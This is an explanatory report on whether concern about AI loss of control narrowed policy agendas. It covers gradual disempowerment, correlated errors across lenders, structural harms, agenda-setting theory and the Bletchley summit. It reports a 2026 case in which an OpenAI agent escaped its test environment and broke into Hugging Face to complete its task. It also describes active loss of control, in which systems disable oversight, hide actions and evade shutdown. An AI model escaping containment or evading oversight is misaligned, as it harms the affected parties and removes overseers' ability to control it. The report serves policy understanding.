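# Loss-of-control risk and the narrowing of AI policy agendas

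## What is the dispute, and which AI failures have no rogue model behind them?

Loss-of-control risk is the danger that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that control is very hard or impossible to regain. Since 2023, governments have held summits, passed laws and founded public institutes with this danger and the deliberate misuse of powerful models in mind. Most of this effort concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most advanced of their time. Critics say this emphasis narrowed AI policy and left too little room for harms that involve no rogue model, such as people gradually handing decisions over to AI, one error repeating across a whole market, discrimination and job losses. Defenders say the fear of runaway AI brought attention, money and institutions to AI policy, and that these later served wider purposes.

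### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models left the environment in which the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Headlines called the agent "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked experts whether the word fits. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks it doesn't, because the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not a model with malicious goals of its own. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both men describe one system doing something its developer had not meant it to do. The other experts' complaints are also about that system,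 which they think OpenAI had neither isolated nor monitored well enough.

The other incident happened in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, and became public in September. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe it in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026) explains how the error happened in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar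 format apparently made it look like any other intelligence product. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so details may change. As reported, the incident is a useful contrast to the Hugging Face break-in. The model gave a wrong answer, as chatbots often do, but it did not escape or resist correction, and the danger came from what people did with the answer. A better-sealed test environment would have made no difference, but a rule that somebody must check AI-generated intelligence against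 its sources might have. Schuler relays CNN's finding that the US military and intelligence community have no single standard for such checks.

The wire story in The Straits Times ends by turning to a different subject, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic earlier that month out of fear that the technology could escape human control. A critic of the loss-of-control agenda could cite this as a clear illustration of their complaint, though one news story is not evidence of a general pattern.

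### What "loss of control" covers

The most widely shared definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that began with a mandate from the 2023 Bletchley summit. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

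Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, a system works against human control by disabling oversight, hiding what it is doing, or evading attempts to shut it down. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would happen only if the system had both the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them, and somebody deployed it where it had the access to do damage. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, so the system doesn't need to resist them. They may trust the system, lack the time to check it, or no longer understand the work well enough to judge it.

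The definition itself does not exclude the passive form, but Bengio and colleagues exclude it from their chapter in a footnote, which restricts the discussion to active scenarios and points readers to a chapter on human autonomy for some of the rest. Other definitions are narrower. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including one from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording concerns control of a single model. Hospital staff might, for example, stop checking a diagnostic model that follows instructions and become unable to do the work without it. Under the Code's wording they would not have lost control, because they could still switch the model off, even though doing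 so would cause them serious trouble.

Barrett and colleagues draw on safety engineering, a field familiar with accidents in which no part breaks. In their method, an accident happens when a system of people, machines and rules drifts outside its safe limits, and they stress that each AI in the system may be working exactly as its developers trained it. This report calls such a case an agentless failure, meaning harm from AI that no person or system intended and that nobody can trace to one misbehaving model. The case of the Chinese ship falls somewhere between an agentless failure and an ordinary malfunction, because one chatbot's answer started the trouble. Many real cases will probably fall there too.

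In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could unfold, in an attempt to connect research on extinction with research on everyday harms. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity's prospects never recover. On the decisive view, which Kasirzadeh regards as the conventional one, this would come as an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips eliminates humanity in order to make more of them. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions wear down the resilience of markets, governments and public trust over years, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

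Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a connected whole affect one another. It begins with a small fault, such as a software bug or a model poorly suited to its task. The fault spreads to connected systems, which build on the flawed output and enlarge it, or it circles back to where it began and grows with each round. Beyond some threshold, a slight extra push causes an abrupt change, as when glass under rising pressure holds and then shatters. The analyst who fed one AI's output into another, and the result into a military chain of command, set off a short cascade of this kind, which happened to stop in time.

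Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the automation of nearly 40% of earlier jobs reinforce one another. This thought experiment shows how the path could work but not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Without some idea of the thresholds, a government cannot tell which everyday harms are reducing society's margin of safety and which are bad but contained. Many people would also object that discrimination is worth preventing whether or not it contributes to the collapse of civilisation.

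Either active or passive loss of control can lead to either decisive or accumulative catastrophe, though people tend to associate active loss with decisive catastrophe and passive loss with accumulative. For example, a system could work against its overseers slowly over years, and a government could give up oversight of something critical in an afternoon by signing a contract.

### Accumulated delegation

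*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the slow, passive route to loss of control. It describes accumulated delegation, in which many small transfers of decisions to AI, each reasonable on its own, together leave people unable to steer or to take the decisions back.

In a short online version, *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit names the central driver as machine alternatives that are more competitive than people in almost every social function, from labour and decision making to art and companionship. This competition can shift decisions from people to AI systems without any of those systems seeking power. Suppose two insurers handle claims, and one lets an AI system settle the simple ones. Its costs fall and its customers get their money sooner. The other insurer can follow or lose business. Next year the same choice comes up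 for the harder claims, and then for which kinds of policy to sell. A manager who insists on a human signature at each stage adds a cost that the competitor no longer has.

Next, institutions come to need people less. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with what they want. Some controls are explicit, such as voting and consumer choice. Others are implicit and exist because these systems cannot function without human participation. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing, whatever its constitution says, and a firm that depends on its staff has to treat them well enough that they stay. As AI takes over labour and thinking, that dependence fades. This can happen without anyone repealing a right, which is partly why it would be hard to notice.

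People then lose the means to object. If nobody needs the workers' labor, a strike costs the employer nothing. Customers without wages cannot take their business elsewhere. Voters can still elect ministers, but those ministers rely on advice that no one in the ministry can check and on systems that no one there could replace. Taking a decision back would mean rebuilding lost skills, at a cost that rivals do not bear. Each handover was reversible when it was made, but all of them together may not be.

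There is some evidence for the small-scale parts of this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI-assisted diagnosis. They also cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. So skill and vigilance do seem to decline in at least some settings. These findings fall far short of showing that a society could become unable to govern itself, and no experiment could show that.

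The argument could fail at several points. It requires AI to become competitive across nearly all functions, including those where people may simply prefer a person. It requires competition to override regulation, although many professions have long kept a legally required human signature. And it requires citizens to let this happen while they still have the leverage to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, argues that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Anyone who expects progress to stall, or society to react partway through, will find the conclusion much less compelling.

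If the argument does hold, the usual safeguards are applied at the wrong stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single agent or defining event, and places much of the remedy downstream, in how society integrates AI and in whether people can still meet their needs. Testing a model before release would catch little of this risk, since the model could pass every test and still contribute to it.

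### Correlated error

Correlated error occurs when many organisations make the same mistake at once because they rely on the same or similar models. It differs from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, because the failures share a cause and need not affect each other. Some arithmetic shows why this is dangerous and why ordinary quality checks miss it.

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of the applicants who would have repaid, and a million such applicants each apply to all ten. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given applicant is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion, so almost certainly none of the million is refused everywhere. If all ten lenders use the same model, they make the same decision about each applicant, and the 5% whom the model wrongly rejects, 50,000 people, can't borrow from any of them. In both cases,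 each lender's error rate is 5% and the lenders issue 500,000 wrongful refusals in total.

| Models in use among the ten lenders | Total wrongful refusals | People with at least one | People with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 500,000 | about 401,000 | practically none |
| Eight lenders share a model, two have their own | 500,000 | about 143,000 | 125 |
| Nine lenders share a model, one has its own | 500,000 | 97,500 | 2,500 |
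| One model for all ten | 500,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Independent models wrongly refuse more people at least once than a shared model does, about 401,000 against 50,000, but nearly all of those 401,000 can get the loan from another lender. With a shared model, applicants can't get a second opinion. The middle rows of the table show that a single lender with its own model cuts the number of people shut out from 50,000 to 2,500, and another cuts it to 125, so most of the protection comes from the first few organisations that do something different.

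An inspector who visits the ten lenders one at a time will find a 5% error rate at each and may well conclude that the market is in order. The problem is visible only when the lenders are considered together, and no single firm is responsible for it. A modest credit-scoring program is enough to produce it, without a frontier model. Real markets fall between the extremes, because lenders with separate models often use the same credit files, and lenders with the same model may set different cut-offs. How much the errors of real systems overlap therefore has to be measured, which researchers have since tried to do.

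### Structural harm

Some harms come from AI that makes no relevant error. Structural harm comes from how AI changes institutions, markets or power. It includes discrimination, displacement of workers and concentration of wealth or influence in few hands.

Freelance writers are a well-documented case. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform, where four months after the release of ChatGPT the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The writers lost income because ChatGPT worked well enough for their clients, not because anyone set out to hurt them or a model misbehaved. There was no fault to patch and no rogue model to shut down, and a safety evaluator could have inspected ChatGPT at length without finding the cause.

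The same body of research also limits what one can conclude from the case. Another study that Bengio and colleagues cite found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation but a 24% rise in demand for machine learning programming. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and overall employment. Some workers can suffer real losses that don't show up in national figures. Whether to treat those losses as a problem for AI policy, for labour policy, or not as a policy problem at all is a political choice, and much of the dispute over the agenda is about that choice.

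The term "systemic risk" is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues classify effects on work and autonomy as "systemic risks", which in general usage means risks to a whole system, such as a market or a society. In EU law, the term means a defined class of risk from the most capable general-purpose models. A politician who promises action on systemic risk could mean either.

### What "pushed aside" could mean

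The dispute developed alongside the policies it concerns. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023, and Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk appeared two months later. A summit in Seoul followed in May 2024. The first *International AI Safety Report* and "Gradual Disempowerment" both came out in January 2025, followed by the Paris summit in February and the EU's Code of Practice later that year. The second international report appeared in February 2026, in time for a summit in India. The Hugging Face break-in happened that July, and CNN published its story about the Chinese ship in September.

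In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make an academic version of the critics' case, arguing that recent discussion of AI safety has narrowed to preventing existential catastrophe. They think this framing, which draws attention to some causes, victims and remedies over others, may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. It may also turn people who doubt the catastrophe against safety measures in general. Yet when they reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, they found a field with wide interests, in which the largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. If they are right on both points, public discussion narrowed while much of the research carried on as before. The review does not cover what happened next, because its search for papers closed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley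 summit opened.

Critics charge that one concern pushed others aside. Economists would call this crowding out, meaning that attention or resources given to one risk come at the expense of another. Critics make this charge about at least three different things, and evidence that it is true of one does not show that it is true of the others.

They often mean public attention. On this account, news coverage, speeches and ordinary people's worries moved towards rogue AI and away from matters such as biased hiring software. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about existential risk, said that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". Front-page space is limited, and a ranking like Hinton's could affect which concerns get it. But people can worry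 about two things at once, and alarm about one danger of AI may make them more worried about others. Surveys and experiments can test which effect is larger.

Anyone can read a statute to check whether it requires developers to assess discrimination or to report an error that affects a whole market. Gaps are harder to interpret, because the text looks the same whatever the reason for them. Legislators may have left lending out of a law on frontier models because they were thinking about rogue systems, which would be displacement, or because an older credit law already dealt with it, which would be a division of labour.

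Money and staff are the resources closest to being fixed. A public institute has a limited number of evaluators, and one who spends the year testing whether models can evade oversight can't spend it studying automated loan refusals. But funding for loss-of-control work crowds out work on a neglected harm only if the money would otherwise have gone to that harm. A finance ministry that funds an institute because ministers fear runaway AI might have funded nothing without that fear.

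This last possibility is the core of the rival claim, that emphasizing loss of control opened political space. On this view, the prospect of a machine that nobody can stop brought heads of government to a subject they had mostly left to specialists. Once the summits, institutes and expert panels existed, other people could use them. The international report offers some support, since it came out of a summit on frontier safety and its 2026 edition has chapters on labour markets and human autonomy. Its writing group includes Kasirzadeh, along with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who both helped write "Gradual Disempowerment". Critics can point to the same edition, which puts the passive form of loss of control in a footnote.

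## Why might a rogue model win political attention more easily than a diffuse harm?

Loss of control could crowd other AI harms off the policy agenda only if politicians and the public took it up more readily. Research on how problems reach governments gives some reasons to expect this, and critics of the AI industry add others. Most of these reasons are somewhat persuasive, but each has exceptions.

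### Someone to blame

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (1989) that bad conditions become political problems when people can trace them to somebody's actions. For example, a drought that seemed a misfortune becomes a matter for parliament if people learn that a water company made it worse. Much of politics is therefore a contest over causes, in which campaigners try to blame someone for a harm and the accused call it bad luck.

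Stone sorts causal stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result, which gives four types of cause. A textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*, illustrates accidental causes with floods and hurricanes, and intentional causes with companies that chose profit over controlling pollution. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Type of cause | Did anyone guide the action? | Did anyone intend the result? | Example with AI |
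|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | No | A hardware fault garbles a hospital model's output |
| Mechanical | No, a machine or a person following orders carried it out | Yes | A claims program rejects valid claims, as the insurer wanted |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | A criminal uses a model to break into a bank |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | A company releases an agent after careless testing |

People who call a model "rogue" usually treat it as a culprit with aims of its own, which makes the cause intentional. Others blame the developer for carelessness, which makes the cause inadvertent. Stone instead lists machines that run amok as accidental causes, alongside the weather, which would make a rogue model a poor candidate for political attention. After the Hugging Face break-in, people told both the intentional and the inadvertent story, and both led back to one company that a legislature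 could summon.

The ten lenders who share a credit model are harder to classify. Their case is closest to an inadvertent cause, since each lender chose the model and none wanted to shut 50,000 people out of borrowing. But inadvertent stories usually include somebody who should have known better, and each lender's error rate is an unremarkable 5%. Stone thought that explanations in which harm emerges from a whole system do badly in politics, because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. The victims may not complain either, since each applicant sees only her own refusals and may well blame her finances.

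Psychology partly supports this view. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) summarises research in which people tend to feel anger when they hold an individual responsible and sympathy when they see a structural cause. Observers also tend to overrate character and underrate circumstances, so they may look for a villain where there isn't one. But according to *Global priority for the care of orphans and other vulnerable children*, a study of why some issues win political priority, it also helps if society views the people affected sympathetically.

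Campaigners can also give a diffuse harm a culprit. Until the 1960s, Americans mostly blamed road deaths on bad driving. In 1965, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the car makers instead, and Congress passed a federal vehicle safety law the next year. Someone worried about correlated error could likewise name the company that sold all ten lenders their model.

Sometimes a problem reaches the agenda without a culprit. *Raising complex public health challenges on local government agendas* describes a Norwegian municipality where many young people were neither working nor studying. The issue rose on the agenda when its advocates presented it as a threat to the area's population and workforce rather than a failing of the young people. This gave local businesses a reason to join in, and groups with different interests could agree on what the problem was. This is only one local case,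 and employers notice a shrinking workforce more easily than a pattern of loan refusals, but it contradicts the idea that a systemic explanation is always a political handicap.

Policy also does not always follow the causal story in the news. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces a shift in newspaper coverage from treating measles as an accident of nature to blaming people who did not understand vaccination, or officials who cut budgets without foreseeing the result. Later coverage blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. As the stories turned towards individual blame, which Stone associates with conservatives, the federal government expanded its role in overseeing and providing vaccines, and states gave local authorities more power to require them. The mismatch is only partial, because compulsory vaccination fits a story about people who refuse, but the coverage would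 not have predicted the public spending.

### Limited room

Even a problem with a clear culprit has to compete for public attention, which *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats as a scarce resource. Public arenas such as newspapers, legislatures and courts have a limited "carrying capacity", because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Problems also need sustained drama to hold attention, which favours an escaping agent over a credit model that makes the same mistake every day.

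In a summary by Geels and Penna, quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Algorithmic discrimination probably belonged to the middle group in the early 2020s, with committed researchers and occasional headlines. According to the crowding-out claim, rogue AI became the celebrity and took some of the attention that the middle group had relied on.

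The model predicts that some problem will lose attention, but not which one. Every problem competes with all the others, so an hour that ministers spend on runaway AI might otherwise have gone to housing or pensions. The critics' claim follows only if AI has a fixed allowance of attention for which its various dangers compete. That might be true of a two-day summit, but it is much less plausible for a national newspaper, which can run more stories about AI.

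Carrying capacity can also grow. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* applied the model to blogs and found that they offered more capacity than traditional arenas. People can therefore publish more, but ministers have no more time in the day to consider issues than they did in 1988.

Hilgartner and Bosk's own model also describes an opposite effect. The arenas are linked, so attention to a problem in one can spread to others and make the problem grow. A hearing about rogue agents produces news stories, which bring in reporters who then look into other uses of AI. Dramatic events can also help people who have been making a dull case for years. Scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public attention until the heat and drought of the American summer of 1988. A near miss like the one with the Chinese ship could similarly draw attention to the checking of AI output,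 if the story lasts.

The push for faster AI development also competes with rogue AI and present harms for political attention. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts AI politics into three camps, each with a picture of the future that pushes governments towards some decisions and away from others. One camp warns of an apocalypse caused by artificial general intelligence, and another foregrounds surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. The third, the accelerationists, regards AI as a leap for civilisation and regulation as a threat to innovation and national advantage. If a government drops a rule on biased hiring software because it wants faster growth, fear of rogue AI did not displace the rule, even if that fear gained attention in the same year.

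*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the "distraction argument" into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading politicians to aim their bills at future developments, and the second is that those effects distract from harms AI causes today. Either premise could be false. Politicians might look to the future for other reasons, and a bill about future models need not weaken enforcement of existing law. The analysis concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, partly because suggestive evidence from 2023 indicates that concern about existential risk can raise attention to other risks. Later experiments address that question more directly. The analysis also compares the UK's 2023 summit to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution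 to others. That comparison is fair only where others take up the remaining problems.

### A problem that fits an office

Officials prefer problems they have the means to work on. According to the study of orphans' care, one feature that wins an issue attention is the perception that it is relatively simple to address. Governments have clear ways to act on a frontier model because it has an identifiable developer on whom a law can place duties, and evaluators can test it in a laboratory before release.

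*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the UK government's plans for the institute, shows the difference. To assess loss of control, evaluators would look for particular abilities in a model, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. For societal harms, the government expected to need evaluations both before and after release, drawing on usage data and incident reports. It described some effects of integrating AI into society as "diffuse and hard-to-measure", and listed developing ways to measure them as a possible research project for the institute. To find a correlated error, an evaluator has to collect decisions from many firms that have no duty to share them. Even an official who cared equally about both problems would probably make faster progress on loss of control, because it can be tested for in a laboratory.

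Sri Lanka's response to suicide by self-poisoning shows how an existing office can shape the way a problem is handled. According to *Policymaking ‘under the radar’*, agricultural policymakers at first saw self-poisoning as a social problem outside their remit. Doctors facing many deaths then began working with the Office of the Pesticide Registrar, which controlled the pesticides involved. In the action plan that followed, four of the six points concerned pesticides directly, and mental health received less attention. This arguably narrowed the agenda, but Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell steeply in the years after it banned the most toxic products, and many researchers give the bans much of the credit. The narrow remedy worked because the pesticides were a large part of what made the attempts fatal, whereas a test for rogue behaviour would not remedy correlated error.

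How well a harm fits an existing agency's remit also varies by sector. Central banks and financial supervisors already watch for weaknesses that many firms share, so they could take responsibility for a correlated error among lenders. Labour inspectors and discrimination law cover hiring, but usually no authority monitors rejections across the whole market. The accumulated delegation of decisions to AI fits even less well, because it spans every ministry and each transfer may be within the rules.

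### Familiar fiction

People already know the story of a machine that turns on its makers, which is older than computers and appears in the medieval legend of the golem of Prague. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that the AI industry has used this history to set the terms of debate, helped by a political culture poorly equipped to question technologists.

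People often cite two anecdotes to illustrate fiction's influence on policy. In 2023 reporters wrote that President Biden had grown more concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, in which a sentient AI infiltrates security systems around the world. In the foreword to the UK institute's founding document, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, conceded that some of the risks were contentious and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

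Neither anecdote proves much. The White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film came out. Biden's executive order that October dealt with workers' rights and discrimination as well as dangerous models, so if the film influenced the order, it did not keep those subjects out. Donelan's quotation shows that a minister, or her speechwriter, thought the comparison with science fiction needed answering, but not that a novel or film persuaded anyone to found an institute. The same foreword also mentions labour markets and the concentration of unaccountable power.

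Well-known films about rogue machines can also make a warning easier to dismiss as fiction. The technology journalist Paris Marx, interviewed by Goodman (2026) in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, dismisses talk of superintelligence as a mix of science fiction and delusion. There is also fiction about slow dependence. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people rely for everything on a machine that nobody understands any longer, and it breaks down without ever rebelling. The story anticipates accumulated delegation rather well, but far fewer people know it than know *The Terminator*.

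### Who gains from the fear

The most political explanation is that AI companies promote fear of a rogue model because it helps them. Lennard (2026) makes this case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, written for The Intercept in September after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for a slowdown. She calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for avoiding harms already known, and finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, maintained in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that the executives are sincere, but Lennard's argument doesn't depend on whether they believe their own warnings.

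However, the executives may have been responding to recent events. They spoke within weeks of the revelations about the Hugging Face break-in and days after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. Lennard also notes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which would be a poor result if the warnings were meant as marketing.

Gebru made a related case on 1 October in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. In her view, company leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable those systems are. She accuses them of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws, and calls the result regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as an industry co-opting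 regulation to put private welfare before public welfare. Gebru had a recent example, since President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed a set of voluntary safety standards two days before the interview.

Other critics expect the companies to profit from strict rules. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that catastrophe narratives can support licensing, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures. Depending on their design, such rules could protect established laboratories from smaller and open-source competitors. Gebru's charge predicts nearly the opposite kind of law. A company might want strict rules for newcomers and voluntary ones for itself, but if critics treat both strict and weak laws as proof of capture, no law could disprove their claim. They need to show what a company asked for, what it got, and who lost as a result.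 The record so far is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from large models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to win regulation by frightening legislators.

*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), a reply from the left written for Jacobin, addresses the charge of "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the companies selling it. Phillips accepts that the suspicion is reasonable after years of hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse. But he points out that the fable of the boy who cried wolf includes a real wolf. False alarms make people slower to respond to a real threat, so the sensible course is to examine each new piece of evidence.

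Phillips adds that many of the people calling for precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. One such academic is David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who called in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) for a moratorium that would stop the companies from building their next product. Phillips's own examples support a somewhat different point. He cites the governor of the Bank of England, who warned about risk to the banking system as a whole. That warning is a good reason to take AI's dangers seriously, but it wasn't about rogue models.

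A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but house fires are a real danger. A speaker's interest is a reason to trust their word less and examine the argument more closely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, examines the argument itself rather than who gains from it. It challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and calls for support as strong as the policy interest the argument has attracted.

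Proving that the danger from rogue models is real would not settle the dispute about the policy agenda, because governments could still neglect harms to loan applicants while preparing for that danger.

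## What did the Bletchley summit put on the agenda, and what did it leave out?

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. The government had announced a narrow scope beforehand, and critics often treat the summit as the moment when AI policy narrowed. The papers from the meeting cover a good deal more than that scope, but they attach few actions to the extra subjects.

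### Two risks for the summit, the rest for others

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction last updated on the eve of the meeting, defines AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms. For the summit itself, the government chose two risks. One was misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

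The summit's organisers considered misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway", together with each country's own policies. They named processes at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; the Global Partnership on AI; the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU; and the G7, whose members were negotiating rules for AI developers in the "Hiroshima process". At home, they pointed to a white paper on AI regulation from earlier that year. The summit was meant to complement this work without duplicating it, a division of labour that can be checked against what the other bodies went on to do.

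Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, justified the focus by how bad the outcome could be. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it came about. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for Sunak, disliked the idea that it was about the distant future. He told reporters that the subject was "next year's models", according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*.

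### A wider discussion than the scope suggests

A week before the summit, the UK government circulated *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most capable models. Its chapter on loss of control first discusses how economic and geopolitical pressure may lead people to hand over more and more important decisions to AI. It then discusses AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

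The first route is largely the argument about accumulated delegation that "Gradual Disempowerment" made fifteen months later. The earlier paper adds that users overestimate how reliable AI systems are and lean on them too much, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. It also compares the problem to climate change, which is difficult to stop even though many people recognise it.

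The paper's version is somewhat narrower than that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the systems can do exactly what their owners want. The paper describes people handing control to "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It gives this handover only three paragraphs, far fewer than it gives to systems that might work against people. It could support the discussion of those systems with laboratory findings on manipulation and early signs of the skills a model would need to copy itself. A note at the top makes clear that the paper was not government policy.

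Other chapters cover displaced workers, bias and degraded public information. The paper also comes close to describing correlated error. It notes that a few companies build the best models while many smaller firms build products on them, and separately that biased decisions are especially worrying in lending and recruitment. Together these points describe the ten lenders who share a model, but the paper never connects them.

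The summit's first day consisted of eight roundtables, four of them about risks. The UK government published the chairs' accounts that evening in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants in Roundtable 3, on loss of control, concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. They also agreed that some decisions "should not be handed to an AI system", and that society needed to work out how to avoid overreliance. Michael Frank wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that delegates had "resolved" to define a set of such decisions. This overstates the chair's account, which records an opinion that such decisions exist but no commitment to list them.

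Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford University, chaired Roundtable 4, on frontier AI in society. The roundtable's summary described societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy and liability, and to test models in the settings where people use them. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used the same word that day in a speech at the American embassy. Frank quotes her asking whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

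Schaake signed a letter criticizing the summit's priorities the same day. Her roundtable's summary therefore shows that critics had a session and could put their views on the official record, but it is weak evidence that the governments present agreed with them.

Governments agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which first notes that organisations already use AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that this creates significant risks. It then lists matters that need attention, including fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy, and calls all of them "critically important". It turns to frontier models, with their "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", only after covering these issues.

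The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to more on frontier risk than on other harms. On bias and privacy, they "welcome" efforts in other forums. On frontier risk, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their own cooperation and adopt a two-part agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies to deal with them. They also promise to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", but set out no programme for doing so. The declaration doesn't mention the concentration of economic power or job losses, although officials had listed mass automation among the other harms in their scope note.

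### What received an action

Governments can mention a harm in a declaration without agreeing to act on it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the summit's main practical results. Governments and companies agreed on testing new models before release, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead an international scientific report.

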